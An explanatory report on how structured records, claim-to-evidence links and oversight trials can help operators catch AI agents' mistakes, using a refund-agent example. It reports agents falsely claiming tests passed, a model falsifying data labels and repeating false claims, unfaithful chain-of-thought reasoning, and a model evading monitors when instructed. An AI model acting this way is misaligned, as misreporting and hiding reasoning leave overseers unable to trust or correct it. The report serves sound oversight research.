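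The "not checked" field is the hardest to fill. An agent filling it in would have to notice its own omission, and if it had noticed, it might have made the check. The retailer could instead require this field for every payment that relies on a policy. Software would search the run for an event in which the agent looked up the policy's dates, and report if it found none. When part of the log is missing, the field should read "unknown", as in Hossain and colleagues' monitor. The five-plane architecture likewise distinguishes a missing record from an action that never happened.

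A required field covers only omissions that someone has anticipated. If a colleague had promised this customer a full refund by telephone, 84 euros would be the right amount, but no field in the record would show the promise. The agent's own list of assumptions might include some unexpected cases, but participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study had reason to be suspicious when such a list was short.

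The levels should also change when a check fails. If the finance department lowered the agent's limit to 50 euros at half past one, the authority field should move to the top and show the new limit and the time of the change. The first view should also depend on the type of action. An operator who has to approve a restart of the third database server should immediately see that the agent changed its plan and never reviewed recent changes, whereas the plan for a routine refund can stay collapsed.

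## Does the record match what the system did and why?

The agent writes seven of the 17 fields in the refund record, and it can get them wrong in two ways. It can misstate what it did, for example by claiming to have read a policy it never opened. Software can catch that error by comparing the claim with the log. The agent can also misstate why it acted. The log is much less useful for catching that error, because it contains actions and results but no reasons.

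### How much of a run does an agent's report cover?

In a September 2026 study, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured the gap between what coding agents did and what they wrote about it. They compared the plan an agent stated, the log of its tool calls, and its final message to the developer. The study covers 5,851 sessions in which developers used agents on their own projects, with 355,942 tool calls in total. Claude Code accounts for 83% of the sessions, so the results may not hold for other products. They also may not hold for work other than coding.

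They define omission as the share of logged actions that no claim in the final message matches:

omission = 1 − (actions matched by a claim) / (all actions in the log)

Suppose the refund agent ends with "I looked up order 7731, read the refund policy and refunded 84 euros." The six log lines on the team leader's screen record five tool calls, because the payment has one line before it and one after. The three claims match three of those calls:

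1 − 3/5 = 0.40

If each of the other 54 events records one more call, the run has 59 calls and the same message has a much higher omission:

1 − 3/59 ≈ 0.95

In the study, average omission was 0.906, so final messages referred to about 9% of the agent's actions on average. This mostly reflects how short the messages are, because the method matches each claim to at most one action. A sentence such as "I edited all 12 files" would count as covering only one edit. The typical session had 59 actions and the typical message only four claims, which would put omission at 0.93 or higher.

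A summary can have high omission and still be good. A good decision-time explanation also leaves out nearly every event, which lets an operator read it in time. A message that listed 58 of the 59 calls and left out the payment would have an omission of only 0.02 but be useless to the team leader. Omission also gives almost no warning of trouble, since it was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where developers later changed or removed the agent's code.

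The agent's final message is still a poor substitute for the log when an operator wants to know how the agent reached its result. A language model that read only this message and tried to list the types of action in the session scored 0.20, where 1 is a perfect reconstruction.

### Reports that drift toward the plan

Agents abandoned an average of 28% of the steps they had planned. This need not be a fault, since an agent may learn something that makes a step pointless, and departures from the plan did not predict whether developers later corrected the code. But an agent that changes course may still write its report as if it had kept to the plan. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measure this with a "repair index":

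repair = LCS(R, P) / |R| − LCS(R, L) / |R|

R is the series of steps that the report implies, P is the plan and L is the log. LCS is the length of the longest series of steps that two records share in the same order, and |R| is the number of steps in the report. A positive index means that the report fits the plan better than it fits the log. In an invented coding session, the records could look like this:

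| Record | Steps |
|---|---|
| Plan | Read, edit, run tests |
| Log | Read, read, edit, read |
| Report | Edit, run tests |

Both steps in the report appear in the plan, but only the edit appears in the log, so the index is 2/2 − 1/2 = 0.5.

Across 2,327 sessions, reports did not generally resemble the agent's plan more than its work, and the index measuring this had a median of zero. However, the index rose as agents departed further from their plans, with a correlation of 0.55.

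Part of that correlation follows from how the index is defined. If an agent carries out its whole plan in order, the log contains every step of the plan, so the report cannot fit the plan better than the log. The index can be positive only if the agent dropped or reordered a step. The researchers controlled for the lengths of the three records, but this does not remove the effect. They could estimate its size by pairing each plan and log with a report from a different session and recalculating the correlation.

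The index also sorts steps into only six broad types, such as reading and writing. An agent that planned to read the current refund policy but read version 6 instead would therefore appear to have followed its plan.

### Claims with no action behind them

One agent in the study finished by claiming "All tests pass." Its log contained 12 actions, but every command it ran only searched the text of the test files, so it never ran the tests. Another agent claimed to have created a pull request (a proposal to merge code into a project), but its log showed only commands that inspected existing work.

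About a third of the 20,641 claims in the study concerned outcomes such as "the bug is fixed". A developer most needs to check these claims, and a list of actions often can't settle them. To find out how many claims lacked support, the researchers first matched file names and commands automatically, then asked a language model to judge most of the rest. They tested this judge by coding 99 of its cases by hand:

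| | Judge: supported | Judge: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Hand coding: supported | 29 | 7 |
| Hand coding: unsupported | 37 | 26 |

The judge and the hand coding agreed on 55 claims, or 56%. Chance alone would produce about 45% agreement, given how often each chose "supported". Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance in the same way as the measure Turan used for his simulated reviewers, is therefore very low:

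κ = (0.556 − 0.455) / (1 − 0.455) ≈ 0.185

The judge's errors mostly favoured the agent. It accepted 37 of the 63 claims that hand coding found unsupported, and rejected only seven of the 36 supported ones. The researchers therefore draw no conclusion from its estimate that 35% of all claims were unsupported. The sample contained only claims that automatic matching could not settle, so the judge might do better on easier ones. A retailer should still test such a judge by hand before letting it tick an agent's claims.

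Newer models seem to make fewer false claims about their work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes coding tasks that the company chose because they tend to provoke misleading reports. On these tasks, at the highest reasoning effort, the older GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. Anthropic finds that its Mythos 5.1 is less likely than earlier models to falsely claim that it has completed a task. Both companies tested their own models, and neither comparison shows how often operators would encounter false claims in ordinary work.

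Asking an agent to confirm its own report is a weak check. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, gave Astra a simulated research task, and the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. When asked follow-up questions, it sometimes repeated the false claims or withheld a correction.

### How researchers test stated reasons

Suppose every action in the refund record is recorded correctly. The agent did read version 6, and the record gives that version as the reason for paying 84 euros. This reason is faithful only if version 6 led the agent to that amount. The team leader can reject the payment without knowing whether it did, because the policy archive shows whether version 6 is in force. Faithfulness matters more for predicting what the agent will do with the next refund, or for noticing an influence that the retailer would not allow.

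Researchers can't read a model's reasons from its log, so they change something and observe what happens to the answer and the explanation. Much of this work concerns the chain of thought, the step-by-step text that a model writes before it answers. By 2023, Turpin and colleagues had shown that this text can be unfaithful. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, then asked whether models use the text at all. They altered it in four ways on eight multiple-choice tests:

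| Change to the reasoning | What it tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cut it short | Whether the model had already settled on its answer | The reasoning changed under 10% of answers on three science tests and over 60% on an algebra test |
| Insert a mistake | Whether the model relies on what it wrote | Similar differences between tests |
| Replace it with dots | Whether extra computation alone helps | No gain in accuracy |
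| Reword it | Whether the exact wording carries hidden information | Similar accuracy |

In one algebra problem, the model had to find 24% of 30%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in its written reasoning, the model calculated 6% and chose 4.67% from the list of answers instead of the correct 7.2%. It had evidently used the written reasoning to reach its answer. On the easy science questions, the model usually gave the same answer even when the reasoning was changed, so the reasoning explained little about how it chose. The larger models of that time also produced less faithful reasoning on most of the tests.

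An answer can depend on the written reasoning and still have another cause that the reasoning leaves out. Researchers look for such causes by adding a cue. In the refund case, a developer could run the agent with and without a note that the customer has threatened to post a bad review. If the agent pays 42 euros without the note and 84 euros with it, but cites only the policy both times, its explanation for the larger refund has left out the note that caused the increase.

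Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, argue that no single test is enough. Adding a cue can expose a justification that the model wrote after settling on an answer. Damaging the text of the model's reasoning can reveal whether its content matters or the model only needs to write something, and rewording it can reveal information hidden in the phrasing. They reviewed disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and found that none reports a set of tests covering all these failures.

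Operators also need to repeat the runs. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model can give different answers and explanations for the same input, so one pair of runs proves little. Asking for an explanation can also make the model's answers less accurate, so a retailer that adds a required "grounds" field should check whether the agent's refunds are still as accurate.

### What recent tests found

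Many current models write a long chain of thought and then a separate answer for the user. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight models exam questions with misleading hints. In 10,506 cases, a model chose the wrong answer that the hint suggested. In more than half of these cases, the answer contained no acknowledgement of the hint, and in 11.8%, neither the chain of thought nor the answer did.

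Where models acknowledged a hint depended heavily on its type. When the hint was a professor's opinion, models acknowledged it in both the chain of thought and the explanation in 58.8% of cases. When the hint involved unethical information, they mentioned it only in the chain of thought in 62.7% of cases. An operator who reads only the explanation could therefore miss the influences that an organisation would want to know about. However, some models may have reached the hinted answer through a mistake of their own, in which case they had nothing to acknowledge.

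Another method inserts a reason into the model's chain of thought. In one example from *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), the researchers insert an instruction to avoid naming Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups have misused his name. They then check whether the answer leaves him out and whether the model reports the inserted reason. The inserted reasons affected what models wrote, but the models did not disclose them.

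These tests look for failures, so they can't show how useful an ordinary explanation is. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured usefulness directly. If an explanation is faithful, they reason, it should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. They calculate the gain as:

NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

A₀ is how often observers predict correctly without the explanation, and A₁ is how often they do so with it. If an explanation raises correct predictions from 80% to 86%, it removes 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, so the gain is 30%.

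The researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who differ in age and one symptom. The models' explanations of their own decisions produced gains of 11% to 37%. These explanations also helped more than other models' explanations of the same decisions, even when the other models were stronger, which suggests that a model has some information about itself that an outsider lacks.

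But 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue, which would kill four men, and making it swerve, which would kill four women. It let the car continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it made the car swerve.

This is better evidence for explanations than the tests with hints provide, but it does not show that the stated reasons caused the decisions. The observers were also language models, and the cases were short yes-or-no questions. A team leader who reads one refund explanation cannot tell whether it is one of the helpful majority or one of the 5% to 15% that mislead.

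### The evidence on GPT-6 Astra

Developers rely on chains of thought to find misbehaviour because models often write about it openly there. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) gives two possible explanations. A model may need to write out its reasoning to complete a hard task, or it may just tend to do so. If this is only a tendency, a later model could lose it.

OpenAI reported a loss of this kind when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It measured monitorability, which is how well a second model, the monitor, can work out what the first one did. The monitor saw different material in different tests:

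| What the monitor could read | Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | Worse at most lengths of reasoning |
| Actions and final answers only | Better |
| Everything | Generally worse |

OpenAI attributes most of the decline to shorter chains of thought, some empty. Astra can also complete many more tasks than earlier models without writing any reasoning. When it wrote more, most but not all of the difference disappeared. In a test with health questions, information that OpenAI added changed Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave a reason that looked independent of that information. Astra's final answers in the same test acknowledged the information more often than Sol's did. In Young's experiment, the chain of thought revealed more than the answer, so operators cannot assume that either one always reveals more.

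OpenAI also tested how well models follow instructions about the form of their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. When their chains of thought were of similar length, Astra followed 60.9% of these instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%, and the older GPT-5.5 1.7%. A model with this much control could present its reasoning selectively, though the test does not show that Astra does so in normal use. Astra sometimes escaped detection when OpenAI instructed it to evade the monitors. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside ordinary text, and found it more likely than Sol to respect safety restrictions.

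According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind also considers Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its earlier models, although Argon's reasoning is still readable. An empty reasoning field therefore doesn't show the retailer that the agent had nothing to report, and a neatly completed one may show only that the model is good at following a format.

### Independent capture of tool calls

An organisation can at least make sure that the actions in a record are right. The Agent Execution Record includes a method for this, in which software outside the agent's control logs each request to a tool and each reply, each command before it runs, and each change to a file. The agent can read these logs but cannot alter them. After the session, a program that Vispute and Kadam call the reconciler compares the logs with the record the agent wrote. In one of their examples, an agent reported a search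 in the Montreal region, but the logged call specified Ashburn.

The reconciler produces a fidelity score between 0 and 1. The score's components include the share of captured calls that appear in the agent's record, how often the tool names match, and the rates of invented and hidden calls. Vispute and Kadam give no formula for combining them and have not yet published results.

A single score could hide the error that matters. If the refund record described 58 of 59 calls correctly, a simple match rate would be 98%, even if the one mismatch were the payment amount. The team leader needs a warning about that specific mismatch. The reconciler would also have to run the comparison when the agent submits the payment, because if it waited until the session ended, it could finish after the recall deadline.

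Independent capture does not verify the agent's reasons. The refund record could have a perfect fidelity score, because the agent did read version 6 and pay 84 euros, and the payment would still be wrong. Capture can also miss actions. If the agent runs a script, the command log shows that the script started but not everything it does. Where records are captured also matters, because agents can falsify some records, as OpenAI's agents did in the transcripts that METR examined.

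### Links from claims to evidence

Systems such as LEDGER link the claims in an agent's report to events in its log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich add that different claims need different links. A claim about an action needs a link to the tool call that performed it. A claim about an outcome needs a link to the action that verified it, and an interface could mark the claim if no such action exists. "All tests pass" would then carry a warning, because the log contains no test run. In the refund case, the links could look like this:

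| Claim | Action that would verify it | Event in the log |
|---|---|---|
| "I read the refund policy" | Opening the document | 24 |
| "The amount follows the current policy" | Looking up which version is in force | None |
| "The customer has received 84 euros" | Final confirmation from the payment service | None, because event 60 shows the payment as pending |

The missing link in the middle row would lead the team leader to the mistake. But a link may also point to weak evidence. An agent could run its tests, edit the code again and then cite the earlier run. The tests could also be too basic, as in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, where defective solutions passed the available checks.

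Fixed rules can check some claims. For example, software could accept "all tests pass" only if a complete test run succeeded after the last edit. Where no rule applies, someone still has to judge whether the evidence is sufficient, and the model judge in the coding study was too lenient to do this alone. Links also don't help with what the agent leaves out. If its report makes no claim about the current policy, there is nothing to mark, so the retailer still needs a required "not checked" field.

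### Comparing stated intent with behaviour

Recorded actions can sometimes disprove a stated reason. Vispute and Kadam suggest checking whether an agent that reports ruling out a naming problem actually looked up the name. The account is wrong if the agent never did so, but it may still be wrong if the agent did, because one action can serve several purposes. For example, the agent that checked the database listener would pass this test whichever of its two possible reasons it gave.

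A developer can test a reason more thoroughly by changing it and running the agent again. For the refund, the developer could replay the recorded results but edit version 6 of the policy to allow only half the price for opened goods. If the agent now pays 42 euros in nearly every run, the policy influences the amount. If it still pays 84 euros, the grounds in its record are false or incomplete.

Even a successful replay does not rule out other influences. A customer's threat of a bad review might also raise refunds, and the developer would find out only if they thought to test for it. Repeated runs are too slow for a team leader with ten minutes. The retailer could instead test a sample of past refunds before it shows the agent's grounds to operators, and repeat the test whenever it changes the model or its instructions.

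## How can one test whether a record helps someone intervene?

The refund record can be accurate in every field and still have no effect on the payment. To find out whether it helps, the retailer has to compare how many wrong refunds team leaders correct before the recall deadline, and how many right ones they stop, with and without the record. Many studies of explanations measure something easier, such as whether people like a display or can explain a failure afterwards.

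### Why ratings and diagnoses can mislead

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, showed people pictures of meals and asked whether the fat content was above a given percentage. A simulated AI system, right 75% of the time, recommended an answer and explained it by either listing the ingredients it had recognised or showing four similar meals. Most participants preferred the list (63%) and trusted it more (65%). But when the recommendation was wrong, they answered correctly 48% of the time with the list and 63% of the time with the similar meals. The convoy experiment described earlier showed a similar pattern.

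In a separate experiment, participants only had to predict what the system would decide. They did equally well with both explanations, and this time most preferred the similar meals. The prediction task therefore did not show which explanation helped people catch the system's errors. Buçinca and colleagues also suspect that asking people to think aloud makes them reason more carefully, which matters for agent studies that use this method.

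*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) found a similar gap between opinion and performance. Its 16 participants rated a new interface as significantly more helpful than an ordinary one. They found somewhat more problems when using it, an average of 2.12 per session instead of 1.75, but their success rates were similar, at 53% with the new interface and 50% with the ordinary one. Confidence is also an unreliable guide to performance, since participants in the controlled study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues became more confident without becoming meaningfully more accurate.

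Ratings can still be informative when people have time to check what they are rating. In *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026), people's overall scores for written accounts of agents' runs had a correlation of 0.85 with their scores for how faithful the accounts were to the trace. A team leader with ten minutes usually can't check an account against the trace.

People who are asked to diagnose a past failure already know that there is an error to find. Yan and colleagues gave participants this kind of task with VibeTrace, and *XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (2026) asked 20 people to explain what had gone wrong in a failed run.

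People may also notice an error without doing anything about it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts agreed less with the wrong ratings, but they revised their own ratings about equally often after seeing wrong ones (21%) and right ones (17%). These figures don't show that the experts failed, because keeping one's own rating can be the correct response to a wrong one. A test must therefore define the correct action in advance and check whether people take it.

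*Insights Generator* (2026) describes a study in which twelve experts each received one of two reports on an agent's failures and then modified the agent. The experts were scored on how well their modified agents filled in spreadsheets. With only six people per report, the study could detect only a very large difference between the reports.

### Scoring an intervention by its result

In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) measured the results of single interventions. They simulated the back office of an online retailer, where agents handle late deliveries, product recalls and damaged stock. Some late-delivery tasks contain the same trap as the refund case, an outdated policy stored alongside the current one. A program checks that the final state of the simulated shop is exactly right, including refunds to the cent.

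The researchers score an intervention in four steps:

1. They restore the shop to its state just before a chosen step, and check that every earlier action gives exactly the same result as before.
2. They carry out one replacement action instead of the agent's own.
3. They let the same agent continue alone, five times, and count how often it completes the task correctly.
4. They do the same with the agent's original action, which serves as a placebo, and subtract its success rate.

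causal repair = (successes with the replacement / 5) − (successes with the original action / 5)

Suppose a supervisor replaces event 24 of the refund run, in which the agent reads version 6, with an instruction to open the other policy document. The agent then pays 42 euros in four of five continuations. When it reads version 6 again instead, it pays 42 euros in one of five continuations, after checking the date by itself. The intervention scores 80 − 20 = 60 points.

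The placebo matters because agents sometimes recover without help. When Canale and Soulis restarted failed runs from a random step with the agent's original action, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. Without a placebo, an evaluator would have credited the supervisor with those recoveries.

An intervention can also make matters worse. In one late-delivery run, seven models proposed a corrected email to the customer, and all five continuations succeeded, compared with one of five for the placebo. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed the refund amount just before the email. None of its continuations succeeded, compared with three of five for the placebo, so it scored −60.

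### Diagnosing failures and preventing them

The researchers used this score for two tasks. In the "autopsy", a model read a complete run, was told it had failed, and chose one step to replace. In live oversight, a model was given only the run so far. Before each refund, cancellation, email, stock adjustment or declaration that the task was complete, the model could let the agent proceed or replace the pending action. It could intervene once per run and was not told whether the run would fail.

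The autopsy covered 62 failures. To exclude failures caused by bad luck, the researchers kept only tasks that the agent had failed in at least two of three attempts, and runs in which at most one of five placebo continuations succeeded. Causal repair ranged from 32.3 to 51.3 points across thirteen models and was highest for Grok 4.7, but no difference between models remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. There were five failures that no model could repair.

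For live oversight, the researchers added 25 runs that were going to succeed, making 87 in total. They deducted five points for every intervention to reflect the downside of interrupting the agent.

| Supervisor | Repair in the autopsy, 62 failures | Repair live, same 62 runs | Interventions in the 25 successful runs | Net live score, all 87 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 47.1 | 45.5 | 2 | 29.1 |
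| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Not tested | 43.5 | 3 | 27.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 32.3 | 35.5 | 1 | 21.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 37.1 | 32.9 | 8 | 19.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 45.2 | 30.6 | 3 | 18.1 |

The net score averages over all 87 runs. GPT-6.1 Sol intervened in all 62 failing runs and in three successful ones, where its interventions had no effect on the outcome:

(62 × 30.6 + 25 × 0 − 65 × 5) / 87 ≈ 18.1

GPT-6.1 Sol scored 14.5 points lower on the live task than on the autopsy task for the same runs (95% interval: 5 to 23 points). The other three models tested on both tasks showed no significant difference between their two scores. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small model whose own runs supplied 41 of the 62 failures, scored about as well on the live task as the top model.

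GPT-6.1 Sol tended to intervene early and make the agent read something, such as an order or a policy. It did this in 81% of its interventions in failing runs, compared with 41% to 48% for the other supervisors. The agent still had to use the information correctly later and could repeat its mistake. In an autopsy, after the run had ended, the model could place its correction where the mistake occurred. Live supervisors had fewer steps to choose from, but this does not explain the gap between live and autopsy results, because 90% of the model's autopsy corrections were at steps where a live supervisor could also have acted.

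All five supervisors intervened in at least 59 of the 62 failing runs, so each would have scored at least 95% if the researchers had counted only whether a supervisor stepped in. But the interventions raised the agents' success rates by only 31 to 46 percentage points. Retailers should therefore check both whether the team leader pressed "recall" and what the customer finally receives.

All the supervisors were models with no recall deadline, and the researchers did not compare different kinds of record, so the results do not directly show whether the refund record would help a team leader. The failures also came from one simulated shop and from small models working as agents. The method can still be useful for a trial with people, because a researcher can restore the same run and apply an operator's action instead of a model's.

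### Better judgement or greater readiness to stop?

A record could lead operators to stop more wrong decisions only because they stop more decisions of every kind. Signal detection theory separates this general tendency to stop decisions from the ability to tell wrong decisions from right ones. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose it as a framework for studying oversight.

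In a hypothetical trial, operators judge 200 decisions with the log and another 200 with the record. Each set contains 40 wrong decisions and 160 right ones.

| | Log | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions stopped, out of 40 | 16 | 26 |
| Right decisions stopped, out of 160 | 8 | 24 |
| Hit rate (H) | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| False-stop rate (F) | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Correct judgements overall | 84% | 81% |

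Here the hit rate is the share of wrong decisions that operators stop, whereas the earlier vehicle example used H for correct recommendations that people accepted. The calculation of d′, the ability to tell the two kinds of decision apart, is otherwise the same:

Log: d′ = z(0.40) − z(0.05) ≈ −0.25 + 1.64 ≈ 1.39

Record: d′ = z(0.65) − z(0.15) ≈ 0.39 + 1.04 ≈ 1.42

With the record, the operators were hardly better at telling wrong decisions from right ones, but they were much more willing to stop a decision, as shown by the fall in the criterion c from 0.95 to 0.33. The retailer might have achieved nearly the same result by telling operators with the log to stop more decisions. If their d′ stayed at 1.39 and they stopped 15% of right decisions, they would catch about 64% of wrong ones, or 25 or 26 out of 40.

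The trial is too small to prove that d′ was unchanged. Even if every judgement were independent, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −0.7 to 0.7, so d′ could have improved or declined substantially.

Benk and Miller (2026) found a shift of this kind in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, an experiment in which 290 people judged whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. Participants who received AI recommendations needed less evidence to say that the theme was present than participants who did not. Neither accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups. People who knew more about the task had a higher d′, but their knowledge did not affect how much evidence they required.

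*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested five models as reviewers of an assistant's restaurant recommendations, half of which broke one of the user's requirements, such as a price limit. The models caught at least 99% of the errors, with or without an account of how the assistant had reached its recommendation. But they rejected 60% of the correct recommendations when given a detailed account, compared with 39% when given none.

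The false rejections occurred partly because the models couldn't tell which restaurant each customer review described. Labelling the reviews by restaurant greatly reduced these errors, although longer accounts still increased them in three of the five models. The refund record could similarly label each piece of evidence with an order number or policy version.

### When extra stops are worth their cost

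By overall accuracy, the log wins the invented trial by 84% to 81%. Whether the record is actually better depends on what a missed error and a false stop each cost, and on how common wrong decisions are. If the record raises both rates, it is worthwhile when:

π × (H₂ − H₁) × L > (1 − π) × (F₂ − F₁) × C

Here π is the share of decisions that are wrong, L is the cost of missing one, and C is the cost of a false stop. Subscript 1 refers to the log and subscript 2 to the record. For the retailer, L is 42 euros, and C includes the team leader's time and the customer's annoyance at the delay.

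| | The trial, 40 wrong out of 200 | A working day, 10 wrong out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Additional wrong refunds stopped | 10 | 2.5 |
| Additional right refunds stopped | 16 | 49 |
| Money saved | 420 euros | 105 euros |
| Highest cost of a false stop at which the record pays | 26.25 euros | 2.14 euros |

In the trial, the record looks like a clear gain because few false stops would cost as much as 26 euros. But on an ordinary day, the retailer would lose money if a false stop took more than about four minutes of the team leader's time, at 30 euros an hour.

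Chen and colleagues make a similar calculation for their reviewers. If half the items are wrong, a detailed account is worthwhile only when missing an error is at least about 15 times as bad as rejecting a correct item.

### Janssen's planned experiment

Janssen has designed an experiment to test his claim that a record must contain certain labels and links to answer legal questions. It would compare three independent panels of practitioners in fields such as data protection, AI assurance and audit. All would judge the same cases, based on European enforcement actions over automated decisions, but each panel would see a different record:

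| Group | Record |
|---|---|
| A | Events, times and whether the system permitted each action |
| B | The same log, with links showing where information came from |
| C | Events with legal labels and the relevant relations |

For each case, participants would answer Janssen's four questions about protected data, human intervention, information barriers and the agent's authority. They could answer "yes", "no" or "cannot determine from this record". Two coders would independently establish the correct answers, and an adjudicator would settle disagreements.

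The main measure is the share of questions each group answers correctly. Janssen also plans to record how often people choose "cannot determine", how long they take, how much they agree and how confident they are. For questions that depend on a relation, he expects group C to do best, followed by B, with A near the bottom. If group A did as well as group C on these questions, he would regard his criterion as false or trivial. If group B matched group C on questions that depend on labels, this would cast doubt on his claim that the labels are necessary.

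By July 2026, Janssen had not recruited participants or calculated how many he needed, and he does not appear to have published results since. A small study could easily miss even a large difference between groups A and C, so he should decide in advance how small a difference would count as no difference.

The protocol also doesn't specify who will add the labels in group C's record. If the people who establish the correct answers also write the labels, participants might only have to repeat what the labels say. Even a clear success would only show that experts can establish facts afterwards, which doesn't mean operators can act on them in time. The question about intervention is whether somebody had the opportunity to intervene, but a retailer also wants to know whether its team leader would have used that opportunity.

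### A fair comparison of log, explanation and record

A trial for operators could randomly assign team leaders to three groups. The first would see only the audit log, the second would see the log and a free-text explanation, and the third would see the log and the structured record. The explanation and the record should contain the same facts, including the missing policy check. Otherwise, the record might perform better because of its content rather than its format. To test the explanations its agent normally writes, the retailer would need a fourth group.

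**Live decisions.** The trial should run in a simulated shop where refunds arrive throughout the session and become final unless someone recalls them. *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026) uses a simple version of live intervention, in which participants revealed a student's reasoning one step at a time and could press a key to interrupt and write a message. But they knew the correct solution in advance and chose their own pace. In the refund trial, team leaders should have to work out the right amount, and the main measure should be the total cost of wrong payments and unnecessary stops. When a team leader sends work back to the agent, researchers can use the replay method to see how often the correction succeeds.

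**Planted errors.** A trial that planted only outdated-policy errors would favour the refund record, which is best designed to reveal them. The planted errors should also include duplicate refunds, false statements by the agent and mistakes that no field covers, such as ignoring a promise made by telephone. People may find omissions as hard to spot as incorrect statements. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of each in AI-drafted messages to patients. Model judges had particular difficulty with omissions, so a retailer can't assume that they will catch the same errors as its team leaders.

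The trial's error rate should be realistic, so if the agent gets 2% of refunds wrong, about 2% of the refunds in the trial should be wrong. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that human inspectors are disproportionately likely to miss rare targets. A trial in which a fifth of refunds were wrong could therefore overstate how many errors team leaders catch at work. Researchers also shouldn't tell participants how many errors to expect unless team leaders normally have that information.

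The trial should give team leaders their usual ten minutes per refund and their usual queue. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a model checked financial summaries that contained planted errors. It caught none of the errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all with nine. Similarly, a display could look useless or unnecessary depending on how much checking the trial allows. Testing in both a quiet hour and a busy one would show whether the record helps when time is short.

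Participants should know the refund policy and have practised with their display until their speed is steady. Otherwise, the trial would partly measure how quickly newcomers learn a layout. Researchers should check participants' experience and then assign them to displays at random, so that the most capable team leaders don't end up in one group.

**An adequate sample.** Suppose team leaders stop 40% of wrong refunds with the log, and the retailer wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 50% with the record. At the usual 5% significance level, each group needs to judge about this many wrong refunds:

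n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.50 × 0.50) / 0.10² ≈ 384

One person's judgements tend to resemble each other, so they provide less information than the same number from different people. If each team leader sees ten wrong refunds and the correlation between their judgements is 0.1, the number of judgements required per group rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, to about 730. That requires 73 team leaders per group, or 219 in total. At an error rate of 2%, each would have to handle 500 refunds to see ten wrong ones, which would take a full six-hour day at 43 seconds per refund.

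At 30 euros an hour, the participants' time alone would cost about 39,000 euros. With 10 wrong refunds a day, catching 50% of them instead of 40% saves the retailer 42 euros daily, so the trial would take more than two and a half years to pay for itself, even if the record caused no extra false stops. A software supplier serving 100 similar retailers could recover the cost in about ten days. Having each participant use all three displays on different days would require fewer people, but practice with one display might affect how they use the next.

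In their paper on compliance testing, Langer and colleagues suggest that organisations could start with a checklist and run an experiment where its results are unclear. A retailer could likewise begin with a small trial to find confusing fields and estimate how much team leaders differ, but it shouldn't use the trial to claim that the record helps team leaders catch more errors.
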